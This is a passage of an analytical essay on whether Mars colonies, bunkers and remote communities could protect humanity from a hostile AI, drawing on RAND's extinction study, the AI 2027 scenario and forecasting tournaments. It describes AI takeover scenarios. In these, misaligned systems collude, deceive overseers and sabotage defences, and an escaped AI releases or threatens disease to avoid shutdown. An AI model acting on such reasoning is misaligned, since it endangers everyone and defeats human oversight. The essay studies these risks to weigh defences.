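Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, makes the best-known argument for spreading out. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), he suggests that superintelligence may destroy most civilisations within a century or two of their learning to use radio, which would explain why astronomers have found no others. He argues that if people lived on several planets, a mistake on one would not kill everyone, and the survivors could learn from it. They could also test dangerous AI on an isolated outpost. But he expects superintelligence to come well before any lasting settlement on another planet.

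The argument works if the AI stays where it was built. Garrett himself gives a reason to doubt this, since he thinks machines would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread through the galaxy. If so, and if superintelligences regularly outlived their makers, astronomers might expect to see signs of them. His explanation for why they have seen none therefore requires most superintelligences to die too, perhaps in nuclear wars they helped to start. A self-sufficient town on Mars could survive such a war. Gottlieb makes the same point about ordinary war. Some object that people would carry their conflicts with them, but he replies that a nuclear war on Earth need not break out on Mars.

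People in online debates have suggested other ways a Mars colony might survive. Killing everyone on Earth might take only one well-designed virus, and an AI able to make it could still fail in an attack through space, or destroy itself while trying to rewrite its own code. It might also care too little about the distant future to act on a threat decades away. The settlers might use the time to build a friendly AI of their own.

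Others answer that an AI whose only goal was to protect a single button on Earth would still want to control Mars, because someone there might one day interfere with the button. One sceptic argued that an AI has no more reason to ignore people in space than people dressed in green. The comparison is not quite fair, because killing people on Mars takes the extra work of getting there. An AI that failed early, or that cared only about the near future, might leave Mars alone.

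A large number for this chance would be hard to defend, though, and it applies to only some of the AIs that could take over the Earth. If a finished colony had a 10% chance of surviving instead of Turyshev's 90%, and most of the danger came in the first 30 years, the colony would lower the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.98%. The 10% is a guess, and the chance of surviving an AI that went on to dismantle planets or block out the sunlight would be lower. The benefit is therefore small but not zero, and a colony would help mostly against AIs less capable than the one Hassabis had in mind.

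### Whether colonies would add dangers of their own

Some writers think settlements would make humanity less safe. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that they would create new military rivalries, and that people who could steer asteroids could also use them as weapons. The philosopher Émile P. Torres imagines vast numbers of separate populations, some with weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. A related argument is that Earth and Mars would become so different in culture and technology that neither could be sure what weapons the other had. Each might then be tempted to strike first, because a war that ruined one planet would not necessarily ruin the other.

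Ćirković (2022), in *The nutshell kings*, an angry defence of space settlement, replies that nothing suggests galaxy-destroying weapons are possible. He adds that people can already ruin their only planet, and that this danger will last until they have another. Critics of the argument that Earth and Mars would drift apart and become hostile point out that Britain and Australia were once months apart by ship without wanting to destroy each other, and that people on Earth and Mars could watch the same news and study at each other's universities.

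These replies are strong arguments against predictions that war is certain. They are weaker as evidence that colonies would be safe over thousands of years, which nobody can know. That long-term risk hardly matters to anyone worried about AI in the next few decades, because a settlement that needs regular shipments of spare parts could not realistically attack the Earth.

A more relevant worry is that settlers might build a dangerous AI themselves. Governments already struggle to agree on rules for AI, and enforcing them would be harder if inspectors had to travel for six months. Settlers would also have strong reasons to automate. But having more places to build AI does not necessarily mean more people will build it, and Turyshev's 1,000 residents would have about 20 megawatts in total, far less than one large AI data centre uses. The danger would become serious only once the colony had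 its own heavy industry and chip factories, which would also make it most useful as a refuge.

### Running further

If Mars is too close to Earth to be safe, people might try to leave the solar system. Gottlieb suggests that Mars could be a stepping stone to somewhere better, perhaps as a place to make rocket fuel.

Suppose a ship leaves at 1% of the speed of light, much faster than any spacecraft so far, and has a 50-year lead. It is half a light-year away when an AI sends a pursuer at 10% of the speed of light. The pursuer gains 0.09 light-years every year, so it catches the ship after:

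0.5 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 5.6 years

At that point the ship is about 13% of the way to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun. It would need a lead of more than 380 years to get there before the pursuer.

Ten per cent of the speed of light may be a low guess for the pursuer's speed. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg studied how quickly a civilisation could spread by sending out small probes that copy themselves on arrival. They considered probes travelling at 50%, 80% and 99% of the speed of light, and concluded that about six hours of the Sun's output could launch enough of them to reach every galaxy within range. They were trying to explain why we see no alien civilisations, and no one has built such a probe. But a pursuer travelling at 50% of the speed of light would catch the ship in about a year.

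People are at a disadvantage in this race because they have to bring so much equipment. Accelerating Turyshev's 30,000 tonnes of it to 1% of the speed of light would take as much energy as humanity now uses in 78 days, even if none were wasted, and the ship would have to shed the same amount to stop. A one-tonne pursuer travelling at 10% of the speed of light would need only a three-hundredth as much energy and would not have to stop. If it struck the ship from behind, each kilogram of the pursuer would release as much energy as about 87 kilotons of TNT, nearly six times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

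The ship's best chance would be to avoid being found. If it gave off 20 megawatts of heat, the James Webb Space Telescope's mirror would collect roughly one photon from it every three hours from half a light-year away, too few to detect it. A mirror one kilometre square would collect several every second, and a superintelligence with control of the solar system could build many of those. It would also know where to point them, because a launch that used months of the world's energy would have left records and probably a bright trail.

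## Studies of whether an AI could kill the last isolated people

A ship to another star is a distant prospect, so almost anyone who hides from an AI in the next few decades will do it on Earth. RAND, an American research organisation best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, has studied how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone here. Three of its researchers, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025, and Michael Vermeer explained the work to general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

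The researchers hypothesized that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They then tried to disprove this. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count catastrophes that left survivors. The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since very little about a future AI is conclusive.

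### Three ways to try

The team examined nuclear war, disease and deliberate climate change. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, lists three ways an AI might cause a nuclear war. A government could give the AI a role in launch decisions, or the AI could deceive the officials who make them or break into the control systems. The team expects some people would survive even if the AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. There are too few warheads to target everyone or contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

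Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and the researchers concluded that enough of them could make the whole planet too hot to live on. They call this "a true extinction threat" that might disprove their hypothesis, though they could not say what an AI would add to it. A bunker would protect people from this heat only until its food ran out or its cooling failed.

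Vermeer and his colleagues conclude that extinction is not plausible in any of the three scenarios unless someone is trying to cause it. That may be right for the cases they studied, but it does not cover Greenblatt's worry that an AI's factories could overheat the Earth as a by-product of pursuing some other goal.

### The last 800,000

The team found disease the hardest threat to judge. They thought someone could probably engineer diseases that together killed nearly everyone who caught them, and that an AI could help spread them quickly around the world. They could not tell whether this was likely to cause extinction, but could not rule it out. The main obstacle to extinction was that the diseases would never reach some people.

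A disease that infected everyone and killed 99.99% of them would leave about 820,000 survivors out of 8.2 billion people. Vermeer believes that a few thousand would be enough to revive the species eventually. To leave fewer than 3,000 people alive, the disease would have to kill all but one in every 2.7 million.

If the 820,000 survivors were scattered at random, Ohio would have about 1,200 of them and a town of 10,000 people would have one. They would have trouble finding each other, and even more trouble running a waterworks. An isolated community would be much better off because it would still have its families, skills and food supply. However deadly the disease was, it would not kill people who never caught it. If the hundred or so uncontacted peoples that Beckstead counted had 100 members each, which is only a guess, they would total about 10,000 people, more than Vermeer's minimum.

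Many other places would try to isolate themselves once they saw the disease spreading. American Samoa did so during the 1918 flu pandemic, and its population of about 8,000 would also have been enough. Refuges therefore matter a great deal in RAND's disease scenario, although most of the useful ones are ordinary remote communities, not bunkers.

The report also considers combined attacks, in which a disease would not have to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres. Such an attack would be more dangerous for a city that had kept the disease out than for a hamlet, which the attacker would still have to find. A group large enough to repopulate the Earth might also die out later, because small populations cope badly with droughts and epidemics.

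### What it would take to reach them

According to the report, an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and the attempt would fail if any one was missing:

- the goal of killing everyone
- control of the necessary physical systems, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade people to help it, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people, and to go on attacking survivors after society collapsed

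The goal may be the easiest of these to supply. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, someone used it to build an agent called ChaosGPT and told the agent to destroy humanity. It made no progress. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, whose plan for masks and clean rooms was described earlier, mentioned ChaosGPT to 80,000 Hours as evidence that people will give an AI this goal for fun.

The last item on the list matters most for refuges. The RAND researchers think that if an AI killed most of humanity today, the infrastructure it depends on would almost certainly shut down, and it would still need to find isolated communities. Henry has three years of food in his tent and might well outlast the AI.

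An AI with robots that could repair power lines and build more robots would not have this problem. It could send some to look for survivors, and Henry would then face the kind of long search that usually finds refuges. A refuge is therefore valuable mainly against an AI that cannot maintain itself.

The four requirements overlap, which makes the list a little less reassuring. An AI short of robots could offer survivors food or medicine in return for repairing its machines or telling it where other survivors were. Its persuasiveness would then partly make up for its inability to keep running without human help.

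Vermeer accepts that someone could create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. He still opposes shutting down AI development, because people value its benefits. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on heat-trapping chemicals, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety. He does not suggest building refuges, even though isolated communities were the main obstacle in his disease scenario.

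### An AI that has already won can take its time

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) argues that the RAND study examined the wrong moment. It notes that conquerors rarely kill everyone they want to rule. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the Dutch population of nine million, and the Netherlands surrendered. Including people who died in the fighting before the raid would not change the argument. An AI could likewise take control after killing relatively few people, then kill the rest by any method and at any speed. A follow-up comment under the article adds that it would have billions of years to do so.

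Thousands of people in the Netherlands hid in attics and on farms during the German occupation, and many of them survived because Allied armies drove the Germans out in 1945. After a worldwide takeover, there would be no outside army to rescue people in hiding.

The Observatory also objects that RAND gave no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to three known methods. Readers asked for an example of another method, and one pointed out that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools. The reply, which named no new weapon, was that an AI in control could order some people to kill others, as governments have done in past genocides.

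The objection about unknown methods is fair but hard to weigh, because nobody can estimate the danger from a weapon nobody has thought of. The argument about time is stronger and does not need exotic technology. RAND's isolated communities survive by cutting themselves off while a disease runs its course, but they would have to succeed at this every year if the attacker can come back every year.

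Still, RAND's finding holds for a sudden attack, and for any AI that needs human workers. An AI can kill people gradually only if it can run the world without them, which is close to RAND's fourth requirement. The two sides therefore disagree more about how likely an AI is to get what it needs than about what it needs. Neither side says much about why an AI with secure control would kill the survivors, which depends on its goals.

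### Bunkers and submarines in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes an AI that has everything on RAND's list. In one of its two endings, misaligned American and Chinese systems secretly agree to share power and create a joint successor called Consensus-1. By then, AI-run factories are producing a million robots a month. People have come to trust the AIs, and Consensus-1 waits longer than a human plotter would because each month makes it more certain to win.

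In the scenario, the AI decides in mid-2030 that people are in its way and releases engineered diseases that kill most of them within hours. Drones then kill the people in bunkers and on submarines, which the scenario covers in half a sentence. Robots scan the victims' brains in case the AI ever wants to study or revive them. By 2035 the AI's machines have rebuilt the surface of the Earth, so a family the drones had missed in a bunker would come out among data centres and laboratories.

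The scenario doesn't explain how the drones find a submarine, or how many bunkers they miss. It was written by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next. This is a good way to find gaps in an argument, because the writer has to describe each step between the present and the end of the world. Here it shows that an AI could solve the problem of running without people before it attacked.

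The story cannot show that its ending is likely. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less probable. If a story has 20 steps and each is 90% likely given the ones before, the whole sequence has about a 12% chance. The authors compare guessing a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and say they are not particularly attached to this version of the story.

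A beginner who cannot predict a grandmaster's moves can still predict who will win. By the same reasoning, the broader claim that people in hiding would lose to such an AI deserves more weight than the guess about drones. But even a grandmaster might lose if they start without a queen and both rooks, so the claim also depends on how much the AI controls when the fight begins.

### Could better air spoil the attack?

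In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the attack in AI 2027 works too easily. He points out that doctors in the scenario can cure most diseases by 2029, yet people have no better defences against a new one. He suggests that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease 4-fold, instant warnings to infected people 3-fold and a modest boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction.

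Buterin's claim that these measures would stop even measles is true only near the top of his overall range, a 10- to 20-fold reduction in transmission. Someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity. An 18-fold reduction would bring that down to one or fewer, so outbreaks would shrink or at least stop growing. With a 10-fold reduction, each case would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 people.

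If they did work that well, the attacker would have to infect many more people directly. If each case infected an average of two-thirds of a person, each person the attacker infected would lead to about three cases in total, including the first, before the chain died out. To infect everyone, the attacker would have to deliver the disease directly to about a third of the population. That is far harder than starting an outbreak in a few cities and letting travellers spread it, though a large enough fleet of drones might manage it.

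Buterin does not expect people to win such a war easily, and he accepts that his medical defences would not stop drones. He says people could succeed only if local authorities outside the AI's control run physical security, the AI cannot hack all of their defences at once, and it has not persuaded people that defending themselves is pointless.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that real events would probably be "a lot less... clean" than the scenario, and said that he and his co-authors had tried to keep the story short and simple. He could imagine a messy war instead of a single decisive strike, but he thought people would still lose because the AI would be more skilled and in a stronger position. For example, France might protect its power grid from hackers but then lose to an army of robots.

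He also asked who would build the defences. In AI 2027 the most capable AIs all work together, so they could delay useful inventions or supply versions that failed. Tom Davidson, another commenter, suggested that a company could ask human experts for their best ideas and become suspicious if its AI had left out a good one. Kokotajlo replied that employees could not tell whether such an AI was hostile or just had somewhat different priorities from theirs, so those who suspected it would not convince enough of their colleagues. That seems likely, and even Davidson doubted that a company would make this check. People the AI doesn't control therefore need to have defences against a takeover in place before anyone relies on the AI to design them.

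Another reader argued that an AI could ignore anyone still hiding in a bunker, because they could not build rival technology without revealing themselves. He meant this as a reason the AI would win. But being ignored would also be the best outcome the people in the bunker could hope for, at least while their food lasted and the surface stayed habitable.

The scenario's writers have since changed their views mainly on dates. *AI Futures Project*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists a January 2026 Guardian report that Kokotajlo had pushed his timeline back. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an essay by six authors, including Kokotajlo, that calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040. A delay would give people more time to build defences but would not make bunkers harder to find.

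### Disease as a gamble

A weaker AI might have more reason to use disease than a superintelligence would. Snyder-Beattie asked listeners to imagine a misaligned AI that has escaped from a laboratory but is not vastly smarter than people. Other laboratories are about to build stronger systems, so its position will get worse. It might set up a way to survive without people and then release diseases to stop its rivals, even if the plan would probably fail. He added that an AI that missed some people in its first attack could rebuild and attack again.

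His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, noted that disease cannot harm an AI directly. An AI could therefore also threaten to release a disease unless people agreed not to shut it down.

This is probably the takeover attempt in which survivors would matter most, but they would have to find the AI's machines and switch them off rather than wait underground. If the AI had a few working robots and a damaged power supply, it would be weakest just after the attack, and survivors who hid for twenty years would give it that long to recover. Finding and disabling the machines would take engineers, transport and communications, which a family living in a tent does not have.

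Snyder-Beattie's plan assumes that somebody stops the attacker. He thinks this is reasonable when the attacker is a country or a terrorist group, since the rest of the world would turn against it. An AI could be harder to stop because it might be running on many servers at once. It might even direct people to make the next weapon while they believed they were making a cure. He also admits that the plan would work poorly against nuclear strikes followed by disease, the order in which Soviet planners intended to use them.

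Wiblin raised the objection that pandemic defences are pointless if superintelligence is coming, because a friendly one would design something better and a hostile one would get through anyway. Snyder-Beattie answered that a friendly AI would still have to manufacture masks and filters by the million, which takes longer than designing a germ. A hostile AI could therefore do great damage even if the friendly one was smarter. This is a good argument for stockpiling beforehand, whoever the attacker might be.

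Recent work at RAND is mostly about human attackers. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports on an August 2026 RAND study that sets out nine strategies for countering people who might use AI to make biological weapons, and calls the risk potentially catastrophic but manageable. RAND has also examined extreme outbreaks, including one in which the germ persists in the environment, and recommends more research into defences.

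### Would defences put an AI off?

Snyder-Beattie suggests that defences could prevent some attacks through deterrence by denial, which discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed rather than by threatening retaliation. Buterin similarly argues that an AI that is already powerful has a lot to lose, so a good chance of even partial failure might persuade it not to attack.

Whether this works depends on what the AI predicts will happen if it does nothing. The percentages below are invented and show each AI's chance of achieving its goals.

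| Situation of the AI | Without using disease | Using disease, people unprepared | Using disease, people prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped, with stronger rivals coming | 5% | 10% | 3% |
| Escaped, and about to be shut down | 0% | 10% | 3% |
| Already running most industry | 90% | 95% | 85% |

Defences change what the escaped AI with rivals would do. It would attack an unprepared population, because 10% is better than 5%, but it would stay hidden rather than attack a prepared one. While it hid, its makers might find it, or it might grow stronger.

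The AI that is about to be shut down would attack with or without defences, since any chance of success is better than none, but defences would still cut that chance by more than two-thirds. The AI that runs most industry would give up on disease and take over by another route. Removing an easy option therefore lowers the risk of takeover mainly from AIs that are weaker or in a less secure position, and does little about a superintelligence with many other options.

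Private bunkers would barely affect these numbers. To stop rival laboratories, an AI has to disable governments, armies and data centres. A hundred people underground would not prevent that, but masks for power station crews and soldiers might. Snyder-Beattie thinks a fight against an AI could require far more people at work than a pandemic would, including some to shut down data centres, so he would want masks for many more people than are on today's list of essential workers.

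Deterrence also works only if the AI knows about the defences. A government that wanted to discourage an attack would announce how many masks it had and let outsiders test them. But the owner of a bunker has a reason to keep it secret, because an AI that learns about the bunker also learns where to look.

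## What forecasts and cost estimates say about refuges

A refuge decides whether humanity survives only when a disaster kills nearly everyone outside it and spares the people inside. If a war killed half of humanity, the species would survive with or without a thousand people in a bunker. If an AI's factories boiled the oceans, the people in the bunker would die with everyone else. Some disasters between these extremes would leave a few hundred or a few thousand survivors. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Beckstead quotes, argues that the surviving population could be close to the minimum needed to recover. A small refuge might then add enough people for humanity to recover.

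Nobody can count how often such disasters happen, because recorded history has none. Forecasts are a rough substitute. The share of catastrophes that end in extinction is:

P(extinction) ÷ P(catastrophe)

If this extinction share is close to zero, most catastrophes leave many people alive, and refuges are rarely needed to prevent extinction. A higher share means more extinctions to prevent, but it doesn't show that a refuge would prevent them. For example, an impact that melted the Earth's crust would have an extinction share of 100%, but no bunker would protect the people inside.

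### The 2022 tournament

The best-known forecasts come from the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 and reported on in 2023. The 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future) worked in teams and tried to change each other's minds. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. It would therefore have counted as extinction if everyone on Earth died and a Mars town of 4,000 people survived. An AI takeover in which few people died would have counted as neither catastrophe nor extinction.

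Rose Hadshar and the institute summarised the AI forecasts, and Bridget Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* did the same for pathogens. The table shows each group's median forecasts up to 2100 and the extinction share calculated from the two medians.

| Cause and group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
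| AI, AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Engineered pathogens, biorisk experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |

The superforecasters' figures imply that an AI catastrophe is about 14 times as likely to end in extinction as one caused by an engineered germ. For a nuclear catastrophe, the chance of extinction is about 2%, close to the figure for engineered germs. We would expect this gap if AI is an opponent and the others are mostly hazards. Scott Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that participants gave AI the highest extinction risk because it can deliberately hunt down survivors.

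By contrast, the experts gave a higher share for germs than for AI. Only seven biorisk experts answered this question, so one or two people could have changed the median a lot. Williams also suggests that some may have been thinking of an AI releasing a germ on purpose, and if so, part of their 33% also reflects the threat from an opponent.

Both groups thought even most AI catastrophes would leave survivors. Alexander lists three ways this could happen: people fight the AI and win, an AI without much of a plan of its own causes the deaths (for example by helping terrorists make a weapon), or the AI wins and lets some people live. In all three cases, a stock of food could help its owner, but humanity would survive without refuges.

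In their written arguments, the teams relied heavily on refuges that already exist. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara, and that uncontacted peoples number about ten thousand, twice the tournament's threshold for extinction. Another thought an AI would no more exterminate remote villagers than raccoons, since neither could threaten it. These are decent reasons to doubt that an AI would hunt everyone down, but they barely address an AI whose industry overheats the planet, or one that removes oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding, a scenario one team raised when arguing that extinction was more likely.

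The extinction share also rises as the forecast period lengthens. For AI disasters, the superforecasters' share is 1% up to 2030, 4% up to 2050 and 18% up to 2100. The AI experts' share is 6%, 22% and 25% for the same periods. Forecasters apparently expected the first AI disasters to come from systems too weak to kill everyone. Supplies have the best chance of helping people in such disasters.

Refuges could do as much good against AI as against engineered germs even if they worked much less often, because forecasters think AI is more likely to cause extinction. On the superforecasters' figures, refuges that prevented half of all extinctions from engineered germs would lower the risk of extinction by 0.005 percentage points. The superforecasters consider extinction from AI 38 times as likely, so refuges would do the same amount of good by preventing only one AI extinction in 76. On the experts'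 figures, they would have to prevent one in six. Preventing one in 76 might be possible, since some AIs might break down early, but nobody has shown that a refuge could do it.

### How fragile these numbers are

Participants disagreed widely about the risk of extinction from AI. A reader's comment under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports that forecasts ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, excluding seven people who put the risk at exactly zero.

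Dividing one median by another can also give an answer that none of the forecasters believes. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 10%, and the chance of extinction at 0.01%, 1% and 0.1%. Dividing each forecaster's chance of extinction by their chance of catastrophe gives 1%, 50% and 1%. But dividing the median chance of extinction (0.1%) by the median chance of catastrophe (2%) gives 5%.

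The figures for germs are less trustworthy than those for AI. The institute's funders worried that a debate might produce dangerous ideas, so the organisers asked about these risks only in surveys before and after the tournament, with no discussion or written reasons. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters cut their estimate of extinction from engineered germs to roughly a tenth, while their estimate of catastrophe stayed about the same. The first survey alone would therefore have given an extinction share several times higher.

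The AI figures vary within each group. Nobody could check forecasts for 2100 in time to award a prize, so the organisers rewarded participants for correctly guessing what the others would predict. The extinction share for AI was 5% among the 16 superforecasters who guessed best and 8% among the five AI experts who guessed best. Hadshar notes that people who are good at guessing others' opinions may not be good at predicting the end of the century. Superforecasters are a small group who talk to each other a lot, which would help them guess each other's predictions.

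They also had doubts about AI that now look mistaken. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, recalled that many of his colleagues suspected recent progress was hype, and that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The superforecasters' median guess for when an AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, was 2060. Alexander thought GPT-4 was already very close in 2023. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% raised it to 1% assuming human-level AI arrived by 2070. Some of their optimism therefore came from expecting slow progress rather than from expecting people to fare well against a capable AI.

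One group puts the extinction share for engineered germs at 1% and the other at 33%, and their accuracy so far doesn't show which to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 of the shorter-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* adds that the questions due to resolve by 2030 may show whether people who are accurate over five to eight years hold different views about the long run.

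### Newer figures

Two studies are more recent, but neither gives a new extinction share. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. They raised this to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. An epidemic would have to kill about 8,000 times as many people to count as a catastrophe in the tournament.

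The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that used the tournament's 10% threshold for a catastrophe. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 was slow, and 10% if it was rapid enough for AI to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. With rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. If extinction still made up 25% of the risk of an AI catastrophe, as it did in the 2022 experts' forecasts, a 10% chance of catastrophe would mean a 2.5% chance of extinction, but nobody has checked whether that share still applies.

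The same experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. Most of the AI disasters they expect are therefore far too small for a refuge to affect whether humanity survives.

### What a purpose-built refuge would add

Forecasts can set an upper limit on how many extinctions there are to prevent. To find out how many a new bunker could prevent, Beckstead asked of each catastrophe other writers had proposed whether a specially built refuge would make the difference between recovery and extinction. He excluded runaway AI and several other threats as too destructive, and earthquakes and hurricanes as not destructive enough. Some disasters, such as a nearby supernova, would damage the environment for so long that waiting underground would not help.

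That left two cases in which people in a refuge might be the only survivors of a period of destruction. One is an engineered pandemic, though Beckstead, like the RAND researchers, doubts that it would reach isolated peoples unless someone made a special effort to infect them, perhaps with crop-dusting aircraft. The other is a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread radioactive cobalt-60 over the Earth. Cobalt-60 loses half its radioactivity every 5.26 years, so about two-thirds would remain after three years, when Henry's food runs out. No one is publicly known to have built such a bomb, and the cobalt would probably fall too unevenly to kill everyone.

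Beckstead is more open to refuges for a global famine or a social collapse. A refuge would hold a tiny share of the world's food, but a secret one might be the only place where hungry neighbours did not take the food or demand a share. After a collapse, it might be the only place where people with food, tools and the right skills were already working together. Hanson would staff it with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, because a hundred people cannot run a modern economy. Beckstead replies that such people would probably survive elsewhere, but he grants that they might never rebuild an industrial society, which is the best argument for including some engineers in a refuge.

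Alexey Turchin, who wrote the open letter to future AIs, reached a similar conclusion in a map of possible refuges. He uses asteroids to show that new refuges would matter only in a narrow range of disasters. Existing shelters are enough for an asteroid less than a kilometre across, and no known shelter would help against one more than 20 kilometres across. He lists unfriendly AI among the dangers that no shelter can withstand, but he thinks refuges could help against armies of killer robots or small drones with limited intelligence and limited ability to copy themselves, and against several engineered diseases at once.

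Turchin also points out that the features of a good shelter conflict. A large shelter could preserve enough people and machinery to restart a civilisation, but everyone would know where it was. Small hidden shelters are harder to destroy but too small to rebuild from. Shelters might also cause disasters, if someone released a weapon hoping to survive it in a bunker. His preferred shelter is a retired nuclear submarine with a crew of men and women who could have children. He still thinks humanity should spend something on refuges, but not make them its main defence.

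Karim Jebari, whom Beckstead also quotes, makes a more favourable case for refuges. Engineers often add safety barriers without knowing which fault will occur, such as watertight compartments that keep a ship afloat whatever made the hole. Jebari proposes doing the same for humanity with isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges, mainly to protect against disasters that no one has foreseen. The refuges would always be occupied, which is an advantage over Henry's tent because nobody has to decide when to go in.

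Beckstead answers that nearly every known disaster is either too destructive for a refuge to help or not destructive enough to require one, and he expects unknown disasters to follow the same pattern. His guess is reasonable, but the tournament results give Jebari some support. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, germs and natural events add up to about 0.47%, while their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. The difference could reflect dangers nobody has named, or it could arise only because the medians for separate causes don't have to add up to the median for the total.

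Jebari's argument is weaker against an opponent that can look for ways around the barriers.

### What it would cost

Beckstead expects refuges to look like a poor use of money when judged by the occupants saved, but perhaps an excellent one when future generations are counted. Suppose a refuge for 1,000 people costs $1 billion to build and run until 2100, and would prevent half of all extinctions from engineered germs. Both figures are invented, and preventing half is a generous assumption. The superforecasters' forecast then implies a one in 20,000 chance that the refuge will be needed and will work. The expected cost is $20 billion for each occupant saved, more than any health service would pay. If the survivors had 100 billion descendants, the expected cost would be $200 for each of those future lives.

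Using the seven biorisk experts' forecast instead makes both numbers 100 times smaller. So whether refuges are cost-effective depends on how much one values people who do not exist yet, and on whether one believes the superforecasters or the experts.

The comparison between Earth and Mars depends less on such judgements. In Practical Ethics' *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, Anders Sandberg defends Musk's motive for settling Mars but accepts that refuges on Earth would cost little by comparison, though he gives no prices. Even at $100 a kilogram, which is extremely optimistic, delivering the 30,572 tonnes that Turyshev's settlement of 1,000 people needs would cost about $3.1 billion, nearly enough to buy a reusable mask for every American. That excludes the price of the equipment itself, which lorries could take to a site on Earth for a tiny fraction of the freight cost to Mars.

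Mars is worth the extra cost only if it protects people from dangers that a refuge on Earth cannot. Sandberg argues that if the yearly risk on each planet is the same, settling a second one at least halves the total risk to humanity. This assumes that disasters mostly stay on one planet and that the colony is already self-sufficient. He says a hostile AI would probably reach both planets, though he thinks spreading out would give people more time to respond. One reader of his essay pointed out that even Antarctica, where the air is breathable, has no self-supporting colony.

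Beckstead conjectures, without making a detailed case, that spending on biosecurity, nuclear security and tests of how to expand food production quickly after a disaster would all do more good than spending on refuges. Food produced without sunlight would feed far more people than a bunker could hold.

Whether such food is a better investment than AI safety depends on a few numbers that nobody knows well. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.074%. By their estimates, halving that chance with better food supplies would lower the total risk by about as much as cutting the risk from AI by a tenth. If the AI experts are right that the AI risk is 3%, cutting it by a tenth would lower the total risk by about eight times as much as the food would. The comparison also depends on each programme's cost and effectiveness, and a food programme in a neglected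 field might achieve its goal far more cheaply.

The tournament's organisers asked participants to make similar choices about dividing resources among the different risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers. The exception was a question about dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on catastrophic risks, for which the superforecasters, after the tournament, put nuclear war first and AI second.

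### An argument about a warm scarf

On Arbital, a discussion site where users could record how likely they thought a claim was, most users who responded agreed with the claim that an off-Earth colony would be about as useful against AI as a warm scarf.

The thread *Establishing a permanent off-Earth colony would be a useful way to mitigate* covers extinction risks in general and includes comments from a Facebook debate. Nathan Bouscal said he had heard no significant disagreement that a colony was "useless-ish" against AI, and that its supporters wanted it for almost every other risk. One supporter compared it to a backup server, which protects a website from faults its owner never thought of. Rob Wiblin replied that something similarly valuable on Earth would cost a fraction as much. Paul Crowley suggested comparing a colony with an equally funded system of disaster shelters on Earth. That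 seems the right test, and a colony would probably fail it for most dangers this century.

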